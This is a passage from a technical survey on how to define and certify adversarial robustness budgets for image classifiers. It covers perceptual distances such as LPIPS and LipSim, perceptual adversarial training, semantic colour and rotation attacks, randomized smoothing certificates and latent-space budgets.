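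| Attack | Medium cap | Called different (%) | Large cap | Called different (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11 | 8/255 | 39 |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12 | 9.4 | 51 |
| JPEG | 0.125 | 16 | 0.25 | 51 |
| Spatial | 0.05 | 17 | 0.1 | 37 |
| Recolouring | 0.06 | 42 | 0.12 | 75 |
| PPGD (LPIPS) | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 25 |
| LPA (LPIPS) | 0.5 | 27 | 1 | 45 |

The researchers then averaged the distance for each attack and compared it with the share of pairs that people called different. LPIPS computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the human answers, well above L2's, and even an untrained network did better than L2.

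That is a strong result, but it concerns averages over whole attacks, which can hide large errors on single images. Sen and colleagues varied the changes to a single photograph and found that a distance between network representations fitted people's answers poorly. The two LPIPS attacks in the table also show that LPIPS matches visibility imperfectly. At the same cap of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. At a cap of 1, they noticed LPA in 45% of pairs, so we can no longer assume the label still holds on the grounds that nobody can see the change. Participants never said what the images showed, so the study has no direct evidence on whether the class stayed the same.

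Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, report measurements that give a sense of the ordinary LPIPS scale. They attacked the confidence scores of four models that answer questions about images, with an L-infinity cap of 8/255. The attacked images had a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving an image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The researchers describe the perturbation as small but do not claim it is invisible.

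An LPIPS cap of 0.08 would thus allow both the average attack and the harmless crop. Their pixel norms differ greatly because a crop shifts every edge in the picture. The crop also scored worse than the attack on SSIM (0.696 against 0.892, where 1 means identical). So LPIPS partly corrects the pixel norm's overstatement of small shifts. But the attack's LPIPS scores again varied widely around the average, with individual images reaching as high as 0.385 under the same pixel cap.

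### Perceptual adversarial training and unseen attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball in place of the pixel-norm ball. Running the full LPA at every training step would be too slow, so PAT uses a faster version that raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single run and skips the projection. When the classifier is also used to compute the LPIPS distances, a T-step attack takes 2T + 1 forward passes and T + 1 backward passes, compared with T of each for PGD.

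Skipping the projection also means the cap is no longer a strict limit, since some training images exceed it. When Laidlaw and colleagues restored the projection in training on CIFAR-10, with the nominal cap still at 0.5, the share of images classified correctly under all the test attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without projection at a cap of 0.4 gave a similar 4.9%. Much of the measured robustness therefore depends on the actual size of the changes made to the training images.

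The main experiment tested whether PAT protects a model against attacks not used in its training. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100, with the pixel, spatial, recolouring and JPEG attacks at the medium caps of the human study. "All five" is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every one of those attacks. LPA uses a cap of 0.5. A model with ordinary training classifies 89.1% of clean images correctly, but no more than 2.4% under any of these attacks.

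| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 attacks | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

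PAT more than doubled the best "all five" score of other methods without training on any of the five attacks. This is probably because LPIPS places the attacked images at similar distances from the originals, while pixel norms place them at very different distances. A single LPIPS ball of moderate size therefore covers most of the attacks. An L2 or L-infinity ball that did the same would be so large that training on it would ruin the model.

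How much clean accuracy PAT loses depends on the baseline. On ImageNet-100, the two PAT models score 13 and 17 points below ordinary training, but the AlexNet version loses nothing relative to L2 training. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version has the best "all five" score, 27.8% (over four attacks there, without JPEG), but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%, against 94.8% for an ordinary model and 86.8% for one trained on L-infinity attacks. The version that uses its own network to measure distance has 82.4% clean accuracy and an "all five" score of 21.9%. Under L-infinity changes of 8/255, PAT models keep about 30% accuracy, while the model trained for that budget keeps 49%. However, the AlexNet version beats the models trained specifically on the spatial attack (64.5% against 53.9%) and on the recolouring attack (67.5% against 65.0%).

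An alternative is to train on all the test attacks. On CIFAR-10, training on the worst attack for each image gave 21.4% accuracy on the combined test and 84.0% on clean images, almost the same as PAT with its own distance. But this took about four times as long, and the designer had to know the attacks beforehand.

The last column of the table shows that PAT models have almost no robustness under the threat model they were trained for. The CIFAR-10 model with the AlexNet distance was trained at a cap of 1, yet LPA at a cap of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 9.8%. The training attack is much weaker than the test attack. It takes 10 steps and tries a single schedule for λ, while the test attack takes 40 steps for each of up to five penalty weights. PAT is thus good evidence that perceptual training images help against other kinds of attack, but it provides little evidence that a model can be made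 robust across a whole LPIPS ball.

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) later studied when robustness to one attack carries over to others. They proved that the extra error under a stronger, unseen attack is limited by the largest movement that attack can cause in a model's internal features, averaged over images. A trainer can't measure this movement for an unknown attack, so they penalised it under the known one and hoped that it would also fall under other attacks. In their experiments, the penalty improved accuracy on unseen attacks, and combining it with PAT gave the best results.

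The expanded version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced eighteen new attacks for ImageNet, many of them plainly visible, such as snow optimised to mislead the model. Training against pixel-norm attacks also helped against these, but a model's pixel-norm score only partly predicted its performance on them. The new attacks are a harder test for a perceptual budget than the five above, which were mostly faint enough for an LPIPS ball to nearly contain them. A dog in heavy snow is still recognisable, but the change to the image lies far outside any ball meant for invisible changes.

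### Quantile bounds on single neurons

LPIPS adds up the changes in all activations, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few neurons. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) instead caps the change in each neuron of a deep layer separately. Using the same numerical cap for every neuron works badly and produces noisy images, because a change of 0.5 may be trivial for one neuron and extreme for another. How extreme a change is also depends on the neuron's starting value.

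They solve this by stating the cap in quantiles. They record how each neuron's activations are distributed over natural images, and let the attacker shift an activation by at most a fixed number of percentiles. If the allowance is 10 percentiles and a neuron's activation on the original image is at its median, the attacker may move it anywhere between the values at the 40th and 60th percentiles. This interval is narrow where natural values crowd together and wide where they are spread out, so the same allowance sets numerical limits that vary by neuron and image. The attack enforces the limits with a penalty that rises steeply as an activation approaches them.

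This makes the budget easier to interpret than a raw sum, since it compares each change with the neuron's normal variation. However, it does not ensure that the image's class stays the same. Many small changes, each normal for its neuron, could together turn one animal into another. The limits also apply only to the layer the researchers chose to monitor.

### Attacks on the distance itself

The main objection to all these budgets is that the distance is computed by a neural network, which has the same weaknesses that adversarial robustness research studies. The network can wrongly give a low score to a large visible change or a high score to an invisible one. The first error is more dangerous for a budget because it lets images of other classes into the ball.

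Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, deliberately produced errors of this kind. They added slight noise to a source photograph and used the LPIPS distance between the original and the noisy copy as a cap. They then searched within this cap for the image closest in L2 to a completely different photograph. Across 30 source images, the results were about 16 times as far from the source in L2 as the noisy copy was, and Kettunen and colleagues describe them as "wildly different" from the source. The experiment did not collect class labels, but it shows that a small LPIPS value does not guarantee a small visible change.

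They also measured how LPIPS changes close to a given image, which explains why this is possible. It rises steeply in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. The steepest curvature was about 112 million times the flattest. Since LPIPS grows with the square of the step, a change in the flattest direction can be about 10,000 times as long as one in the steepest direction for the same LPIPS. PPGD's step formula favours these flat directions.

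Unlike this search, LPA is a classifier attack, designed to cause misclassification rather than to make the picture look different. That may be why people overlooked more than half of its large changes. A claim about the whole ball, such as a certificate, would still have to hold for the worst images in it.

The opposite error is also easy to produce. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 patch comparisons from Zhang and colleagues in which every participant had preferred the same copy. They altered the preferred copy until the metric ranked it below the other. Their PGD attack could change each value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or just under 4/255 of the brightness range, and they checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible. The table shows the percentage of initially correct rankings that flipped. The one-pixel attack changes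 a single pixel and needs only the metric's output.

| Metric | Correct before attack | Flipped by PGD | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

DISTS is another learned distance, designed to tolerate small differences in texture and alignment. It is as accurate as LPIPS here and much harder to flip with PGD, so a learned distance can be accurate without being as fragile as LPIPS. However, changing a single pixel still flips DISTS two thirds of the time.

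When LPIPS overstates changes, the LPIPS ball leaves out some invisible ones, and PAT never trains on them. This hurts the defender but doesn't help an attacker working within the LPIPS budget. LPIPS thus has both kinds of misalignment that Tramèr and colleagues described for pixel norms.

### Metrics built to resist attack

Kettunen and colleagues proposed E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the two images, including shifts, flips, and changes of colour and scale. An attack then has to fool the network on all of them together. In the search for a different-looking image, results stayed within 3 times the noisy copy's distance, down from 16 times. E-LPIPS agreed with people about as well as plain LPIPS did, scoring 69.16% on the patch comparisons, while two versions of plain LPIPS scored 68.65% and 70.07%.

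E-LPIPS's protection is incomplete. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 images with a spatial attack on LPIPS and tested them on other metrics. The images flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, but only 6% of the correct rankings from plain LPIPS with VGG. The attack used no knowledge of E-LPIPS, so one aimed at it would presumably flip more.

A more direct approach is to train the metric on attacked images. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, describe R-LPIPS, their group's earlier metric, as LPIPS with adversarial training. This gives robustness in experiments but no proof. LipSim adds a proof by using a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, measured in L2. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. The network turns each image into a vector f(x) of length 1, and the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between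 their vectors. It follows that

|d(x, y) − d(x + δ, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

for every change δ. The network learned to imitate DreamSim, a distance that combines three large vision models, and then trained on human similarity judgements.

The next table shows how often each metric agreed with people about which of two variations was closer to a reference image. The attacker changed the reference image within an L2 cap. DINO is one of the three models inside DreamSim.

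| Metric | No attack | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 2.0 | L2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.16 | 46.27 | 16.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| DINO | 94.52 | 81.91 | 59.04 | 19.29 | 6.35 |
| LipSim | 85.58 | 82.89 | 79.82 | 72.20 | 61.84 |

An L2 change of 2.0 makes DreamSim wrong almost every time, even though it amounts to little more than one brightness step per color value when spread evenly over a 224×224 image. LipSim is about 11 points less accurate than DreamSim without an attack but far more accurate under one. Its proven accuracy is lower. For a version that agrees with people 82.89% of the time, the certificate covers 66.39% of comparisons against L2 changes of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 23.46% at 108/255 (about 0.42).

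These guarantees are stated in pixel L2, so they still depend on the norm that the perceptual distance was meant to replace. The inequality prevents a small pixel change from producing a large distance, which is the error that Ghildyal and Liu exploited, but it does not prevent two very different images from getting a small distance, which is the error that matters for label preservation. Even a metric that gave every pair a distance of zero would satisfy it. LipSim's training on human judgements discourages this second error, but the certificate does not rule it out.

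Newer metrics lose less accuracy in becoming robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) starts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and fine-tunes it on attacked images without using labels. The resulting distance agrees with human judgements better than existing metrics do when none of them has been trained on similarity judgements. After such training, it matches the best of them and stays robust. If this result holds up under stronger attacks, researchers setting a budget no longer have to choose between LipSim's resistance to attack and DreamSim's accuracy.

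Accuracy alone is a poor guide for choosing a metric. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim on 10,000 pairs of texture images per method. A good metric should put two crops of the same real texture closer together than a real crop and a generated one. DreamSim did this most consistently, but it is also the metric whose judgment a barely visible change can reverse.

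Some recent attack papers therefore report several distances. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) gives nine quality scores, including LPIPS and DISTS, on the grounds that single scores can disagree on adversarial images and can themselves be attacked. Reporting several scores is sensible for describing finished images, but a budget needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Requiring an image to pass all nine would exclude more class changes, but also any harmless change that a single metric overstates.

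Except for the few that score an image by itself, these distances also need an original to compare with. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) includes NatADiff in its comparison. This attack generates a new picture from the class label instead of editing a photograph, so LPIPS measures the distance between two different pictures of, say, a goldfinch. That distance will probably be large even if the attack has kept the class perfectly, so a cap on LPIPS cannot serve as the attack's budget.

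## Can a budget be stated in natural units, and can robustness within it be proved?

To state a budget in natural units, write T for a fixed procedure that changes an image, such as rotation, and θ for its settings, such as the angle. The attacker may then use any image

x′ = T(x, θ), with θ in a stated range Θ

and no other. Checking this budget takes no auxiliary network, and a reader needs no technical background to understand it.

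Suppose T rotates a CIFAR-10 image by r degrees and then adds b to every colour value, with r between −10 and 10 and b between −0.2 and 0.2. The attacker chooses two numbers instead of 3,072, so the allowed images form a two-dimensional set. Setting r = 0 and b = 0.2 brightens the whole picture evenly. If no value reaches the maximum, this change has an L-infinity size of 0.2, or 51/255, which is more than six times the usual cap, and an L2 size of √3072 × 0.2, or about 11.1, which is 22 times the usual cap. Yet a change of only 1/255 to every second pixel is forbidden, because no choice of r and b produces it.

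Having so few settings also makes label preservation easier to check. A person can look at the four extreme combinations and a few in between, and judge whether the photograph keeps its label across the range. A pixel-norm ball has too many extremes to check this way.

### Colour, texture and faces

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran attacked classifiers by shifting the colours of images. They described each pixel by hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (how bright it is). The attack uses two numbers per image, a hue shift and a saturation shift, each applied to all pixels, and leaves value unchanged. It draws hue shifts at random from the whole wheel and saturation shifts from a range that starts at zero and widens with each try, for up to 1,000 tries. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.6%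 to 5.7%, and that of the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. The first try succeeded for more than 14% of images. Training on images with randomly shifted colours raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%.

Hosseini and Poovendran require that a human viewer see the same object before and after the attack, but their program cannot check this. They rely on psychological research showing that people name objects by shape more than by colour. Since the attack could change hue without limit, it preserved labels only if colour never decided the class. That is plausible for CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, but ImageNet has separate classes for oranges and lemons. *SCOOTER* (2025) later tested this attack with human participants.

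*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) lets the changes vary across the picture. Its colour attack uses a network that colours greyscale photographs with the help of colour hints, and searches for hints that lead to a misclassification. To keep the result believable, the attack starts with 50 hints copied from areas of the original where the network predicts the colour with high confidence. A road therefore stays grey, while an umbrella can become almost any colour. A second attack blends in texture from an image of the target class and stops after a fixed number of small steps. Against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the colour attack produced the chosen wrong label 99.8% of the time and the texture attack 98.0%. The numbers of hints and steps limit the change, but they are program settings, and a reader can't judge from them how different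 the picture may look, as they could from a limit in degrees.

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues extended the approach to face attributes in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019). No simple formula can add glasses to a photograph, so a generative model has to make the edit, which leads towards defining budgets in the model's latent space.

### Several changes at once

An attacker who can both rotate and darken an image will probably do both. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023) built an attack that combines five semantic changes and, optionally, an L-infinity perturbation. According to the paper's appendix, hue may move anywhere on the color wheel, saturation and contrast may be multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, rotation may reach 10 degrees either way, and brightness may change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L-infinity caps are the usual ones.

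The attack uses PGD to search for the size of each change. PGD updates the setting instead of the pixels, so the projection only clips that setting to its range. For rotation, the attack takes seven steps of about 3.6 degrees each during training.

The order matters too, because brightness and contrast changes cut off values above 1. If a pixel starts at 0.9, adding 0.2 takes it to the limit of 1, and multiplying by 0.7 then gives 0.7. In the reverse order, the pixel goes to 0.63 and then 0.83. Six changes have 720 possible orders, so the attack does not try them all. Instead, it keeps a table with a weight for each change at each position in the sequence. To update the table, it blends all the changes at every position according to their weights, and computes which weights would raise the model's loss on the resulting image. It then rescales the table so that each row and column sums to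 1, and a standard matching algorithm picks the best single order.

Generalized adversarial training (GAT) trains on the resulting images. Hsiung and colleagues start from a model already trained on L-infinity attacks, because training from scratch was unstable. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50 models under the attack that searches for the order in which to apply the perturbations.

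| Dataset | Training | Clean | Five semantic changes | With L-infinity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity attacks | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, own distance | 82.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PAT, AlexNet distance | 71.6 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAT | 82.1 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity attacks | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
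| ImageNet | GAT | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The L-infinity and PAT models did worse than ordinary models on the five semantic changes. PAT had done well against the recolouring attack of Laidlaw and colleagues, but that attack changed colours much less than a hue shift across the whole colour wheel. Robustness inside a small ball, whether measured in pixels or LPIPS, evidently did not extend to these larger changes.

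Searching for the worst settings during training also helped. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned another robust network on random semantic changes, and it had 47.5% accuracy under the five-part attack, compared with 67.8% for the corresponding GAT model.

They also compared how AutoAttack and the composite attack rank the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. The rank correlation was only 0.36 when the composite attack applied its changes in random order, and 0.38 when it used an order found by search. They take this as a sign that pixel-norm rankings are incomplete. However, the rank correlation between the two versions of the composite attack was just 0.16. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing ten models with similar scores.

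Combining factors makes it harder to guarantee that an image keeps its label. On ImageNet, the ordinary model had 50.9% accuracy when the attacker could change only hue, 33.4% with saturation and rotation added, and 21.1% with all five factors. Some of this decline may occur because a photograph that is still recognisable after any one change at its limit may not be after all five.

### Randomized smoothing

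The attacks above can find failures but can't prove that none remain. Testing many angles can't prove it either, because the model might fail at an angle between two that passed. A certificate has to cover the whole range. The most widely used certification method for large networks is randomized smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

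The method turns an existing classifier f into a new classifier g, and the guarantee applies to g, not f. To classify an image x, g adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

Imagine the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x, and suppose f calls 90% of the cloud "horse". If an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud moves with it and mostly overlaps its old position. The "horse" share can therefore fall only so fast. It falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the "horse" images from the rest and the attacker moves straight towards it. (A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proves that no other arrangement is worse.) For 90% of a Gaussian cloud to lie on one side of a flat boundary, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre. "Horse" keeps its majority until the centre reaches that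 boundary. So g cannot change its answer within the L2 radius

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the winning share and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from samples. If that bound is not above one half, g abstains. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.5σ. If 100,000 copies all do, the radius is about 3.8σ. More noise can thus give a larger radius, but only if f still classifies the noisy images correctly, so developers usually train f on noisy images too.

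### Certifying blur and rotation

The standard guarantee covers an L2 ball, which is far too small to contain a visibly rotated photograph. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) smooth the classifier over the transformation instead. To certify against blur, the smoothed classifier classifies many copies of the image, each blurred by a random amount, and takes the most likely class.

This works neatly when two applications of a transformation are equivalent to one. Gaussian blur has this property if we measure it by its squared radius:

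T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, α + β)

If an attacker blurs the image by α and g then adds a random blur β, the result is the original image blurred by a total of α + β. The attack only shifts the random amount of blur by α, so the overlap argument applies again, but in one dimension.

The noise can also suit the transformation. Blur is never negative, and Li and colleagues found that drawing it from an exponential distribution gives larger guarantees than a Gaussian. If the random blur has mean m and the winning class has probability p, the overlap argument covers every attack up to

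α < m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

At p = 0.99, this is 3.9 times the average random blur.

Rotation and scaling lack this property because a digital image is a grid. After a 15-degree rotation, most points of the new grid lie between old pixels, and the program fills them in by averaging the nearest four. A second 15-degree rotation averages these values again. The result looks almost the same as a single 30-degree rotation, but the pixel values differ. Because of this difference, called the interpolation error, an attacker's rotation does not simply shift the random angle.

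Li and colleagues handle rotation in four steps.

1. Choose many closely spaced angles across the range.
2. Rotate the image to each of them and compute an ordinary L2 certificate there, using Gaussian pixel noise.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far, in L2, the image at any other angle can be from the nearest chosen one.
4. If this limit is below the smallest certified radius, the L2 balls cover the whole range and the prediction is constant over it.

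Step 3 measures the pixel differences at finer intervals between the chosen angles and proves a limit on how fast these differences can grow in the remaining gaps. One CIFAR-10 setting used 556 chosen angles with 200 finer points per gap, and the classifier has to be run only at the 556 angles. The proof still depends on the pixel norm, because it links a budget in degrees to a chain of L2 balls.

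The table shows their ImageNet results as percentages. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Without an attack, the ordinary model scores 74.4%.

| Allowed change | Certified accuracy | Certified model, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
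| Brightness ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30° with brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |

For blur and brightness, the proof covers nearly every image that survived the attacks. For rotation, 7.4% of images survived the attacks but have no proof, so they may or may not be safe. The certified model did barely better than the ordinary one under rotation attacks and much worse under scaling attacks, because training it for certification lowered its accuracy on clean images. Its advantage for these two transformations is that it comes with a proof. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for rotations within 30 degrees was 63.6%, compared with at most 49.37% for earlier methods.

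A certified range can be so wide that the label no longer fits some of the images in it. On MNIST, Li and colleagues report 90.6% certified accuracy for blur up to a squared radius of 36, which is a standard deviation of six pixels. The digits are only about 20 pixels tall, so that much blur probably leaves little more than a smudge. On ImageNet, a shift of 100 pixels can push a small object near the edge out of the 224-pixel frame. The certificate still holds in these cases, but readers can notice the problem much more easily when the budget is in natural units than when it is an L2 radius.

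### Noise shaped by similar images

TSS needs a formula for each transformation. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, instead estimate from data how images naturally vary. For each image x, they find its 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset and compute the principal directions, the independent directions in which the neighbours differ most from one another. For a face, these might involve the mouth, the skin tone or the lighting. They then add more noise in directions where the neighbours vary a lot:

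noise ~ N(0, σ²Σ), where Σ = UΛUᵀ

Σ is the covariance of the neighbours, the columns of U are the principal directions and Λ holds the variance λ along each. Dividing each direction by its standard deviation √λ turns this into ordinary round noise, so the standard guarantee applies with r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Converted back, the certified ball becomes an ellipsoid,

z = x + UΛ^(1/2)v, with ‖v‖₂ ≤ r

which reaches r√λ along each principal direction. If r is 0.7 and the neighbours have a standard deviation of 4 in some direction, the ellipsoid extends 2.8 that way. The natural unit here is the amount by which similar images differ.

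The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a network that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy on a sample of 100 images was 92% with the shaped noise and 45% with ordinary round noise. The network's accuracy without smoothing was also 92%.

This gap is weaker evidence about the effect of the noise's shape than it seems, because Σ also changes the noise's size. At the same σ of 0.5, the typical L2 size was 194 for the round noise and 30 for the shaped noise. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a comparison with noise of equal size. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

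| Noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Round, full size | 45 | 45 |
| Round, same size as shaped noise | 80 | 47 |
| Same size, equal in all principal directions | 89 | 82 |
| Shaped by the neighbours' variances | 91 | 86 |

At σ = 0.5, shrinking the round noise to the same size closes 35 points of the 46-point gap in this run. Restricting it to the principal directions adds 9 points, and weighting those directions by their variances adds 2 (two photographs). At σ = 1.0, the choice of directions matters much more, accounting for 35 points. The method therefore has a real advantage under heavy noise, but the comparison of 92% with 45% overstates its advantage at σ = 0.5.

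The 45% also comes from a model that, under heavy round noise, classified every photograph as "no smile". At σ = 0.5 the average certified radius was 0.75, the maximum possible with 100 samples, so the votes were essentially unanimous. Unlike Li and colleagues, Niazi and colleagues had not trained the network on noisy images. A network trained that way would probably perform better under this noise, and it would be a fairer baseline.

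The two certificates also cover different changes. The round one covers all 150,528 colour values, while the ellipsoid covers at most 500 directions and has no width in the others, so an ordinary pixel attack would almost certainly fall outside it. The ellipsoid's guarantee also doesn't apply if the attacker submits the changed image z instead of x. The proof keeps the noise shape computed at x, but a system that receives only z would compute a different shape from z's neighbours. The ellipsoid certificate is therefore better read as a measure of how stable the model is around a known photograph than as protection against an attacker.

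The certificate also doesn't show that the true class stays the same. The method selects neighbours without using labels, so the principal directions may well run from smiling to unsmiling faces. Niazi and colleagues' examples of shaped noise include altered smiles and mouths that open or close. If a noisy copy no longer smiles and the network still predicts "smile", that mistaken vote enlarges the certificate. Tramèr and colleagues found the same invariance failure in a certified digit classifier.

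Nobody has labelled images from inside the ellipsoid, so how often the class changes there is unknown. The ellipsoid is much smaller than the noise, which makes class changes less likely. At σ = 0.5, measured in the neighbours' standard deviations, a typical noise sample has a length of about 11 over the 500 directions, while the average certified radius is 0.68. But the guarantee therefore does not cover most of the visible variation in those examples.

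Smoothing can also use a generator to supply the variation. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) generates views of the target in a radar image from other angles instead of adding noise to the image. With the same number of samples, this method was more accurate under attack than randomized smoothing but needed more computation.

### Naming a factor in words

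A model proven stable under rotation and blur may still fail in fog, because a parametric budget covers only the factors someone has listed. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, try to cover more factors by letting the user describe them in text. Their method works on models such as CLIP, which turn images and captions into vectors of length 1 and classify an image by finding the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

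A pair of captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", defines a plane in this vector space. The method splits the image's vector into a part of length r inside the plane and a remainder z⊥, and then rotates only the first part:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane. As φ grows, the vector moves from the first caption towards the second. The difference between any two labels' scores is then a constant plus a sine wave in φ, so the exact points where the prediction changes can be calculated without sampling. For one photograph of gyoza, with the range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the prediction held up to 0.77 and then became "samosa".

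The user no longer needs a formula for triangularity, but the budget has no natural unit. An extent of 0.77 has no meaning outside this model, and the certificate covers points on a curve in the model's vector space that may not match any actual photograph. The true class is also unclear in this example. The dataset images closest to the end of the curve were samosas, so the model's changed answer may have been correct.

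### A safe range depends on the class

Even for a listed factor, one range rarely suits every class. A handwritten 0 stays a 0 when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9. The 6 stops being a 6 somewhere before 180 degrees, at a point that depends on the handwriting. An arrow on a road sign likewise gives a different instruction after a quarter turn. A range narrow enough for the 6 leaves out most of the rotations that a good classifier should handle for the 0, while a range wide enough for the 0 penalises a model for reading the turned 6 correctly. Tramèr and colleagues described the same dilemma for ε, and changing the unit to degrees does not remove it.

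Measuring rotation in degrees makes it practical to set a separate range for each class. Someone can rotate a few dozen sixes, note where readers begin to disagree and write down a limit, which would not work for an L-infinity cap. In a benchmark, the known label selects the range, but a deployed system does not know the label and would have to use the range for the class it has predicted. If an attacker has already made the model classify a 6 as a 9, the system will use the limits for nines.

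## What does a budget in a generative model's latent space limit?

Some edits, such as changing a person's expression, need a generative model. To make them, the attacker changes a latent code, the list of numbers z that the model's generator G turns into an image. The latent space is the space of all such codes. After training, nearby codes usually produce similar images. Moving a face's code in one direction may age the person, while moving it in another may turn the head.

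An attacker who wants to edit an existing photograph first needs a code that reproduces it. Finding this code is known as inversion. A common method starts from a guess, generates the image, compares it with the photograph and adjusts the code by gradient descent until the two nearly match. The attacker may then submit any image

x′ = G(z + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

where β is the latent budget and the norm is usually L2.

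The budget is still a norm ball, but in latent coordinates. For a small latent step δ, the image changes by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the generator G at z. Suppose a step of length 1 in one latent direction turns the head and changes the image by an L2 distance of 40, while a step of the same length in another direction lightens the eyes and changes the image by 2. Both steps use the same amount of the budget. In pixel space, the ball therefore becomes a curved patch that is long in some directions, short in others, and has no width in directions the generator cannot produce.

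This allows large, coherent changes that a pixel norm would forbid, and it should exclude most pixel noise. But the formula doesn't include the true class. Gradually moving one person's code can make the generator produce someone else, and β only limits how far the attacker may move it. Tramèr and colleagues' argument about misaligned distances therefore also applies to β.

Inversion also introduces errors. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) passed unattacked photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Averaged over the classifiers they tested, 10.2% of the reconstructions already counted as successful attacks. A fair test at a small β should therefore compare the attacked image with the reconstruction as well as with the original photograph.

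### Keeping the label's coordinates fixed

An early method called AdvMix restricted which parts of the code could change. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, split the code into a part z∥ that may affect the label and a part z⊥ that does not. The attacker keeps the first part and replaces the second:

x′ = G(z∥, z̃⊥)

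If the split is right, every allowed image keeps its class, however different it looks, because the attacker cannot change anything that determines the class. No distance therefore has to be aligned with the true classes.

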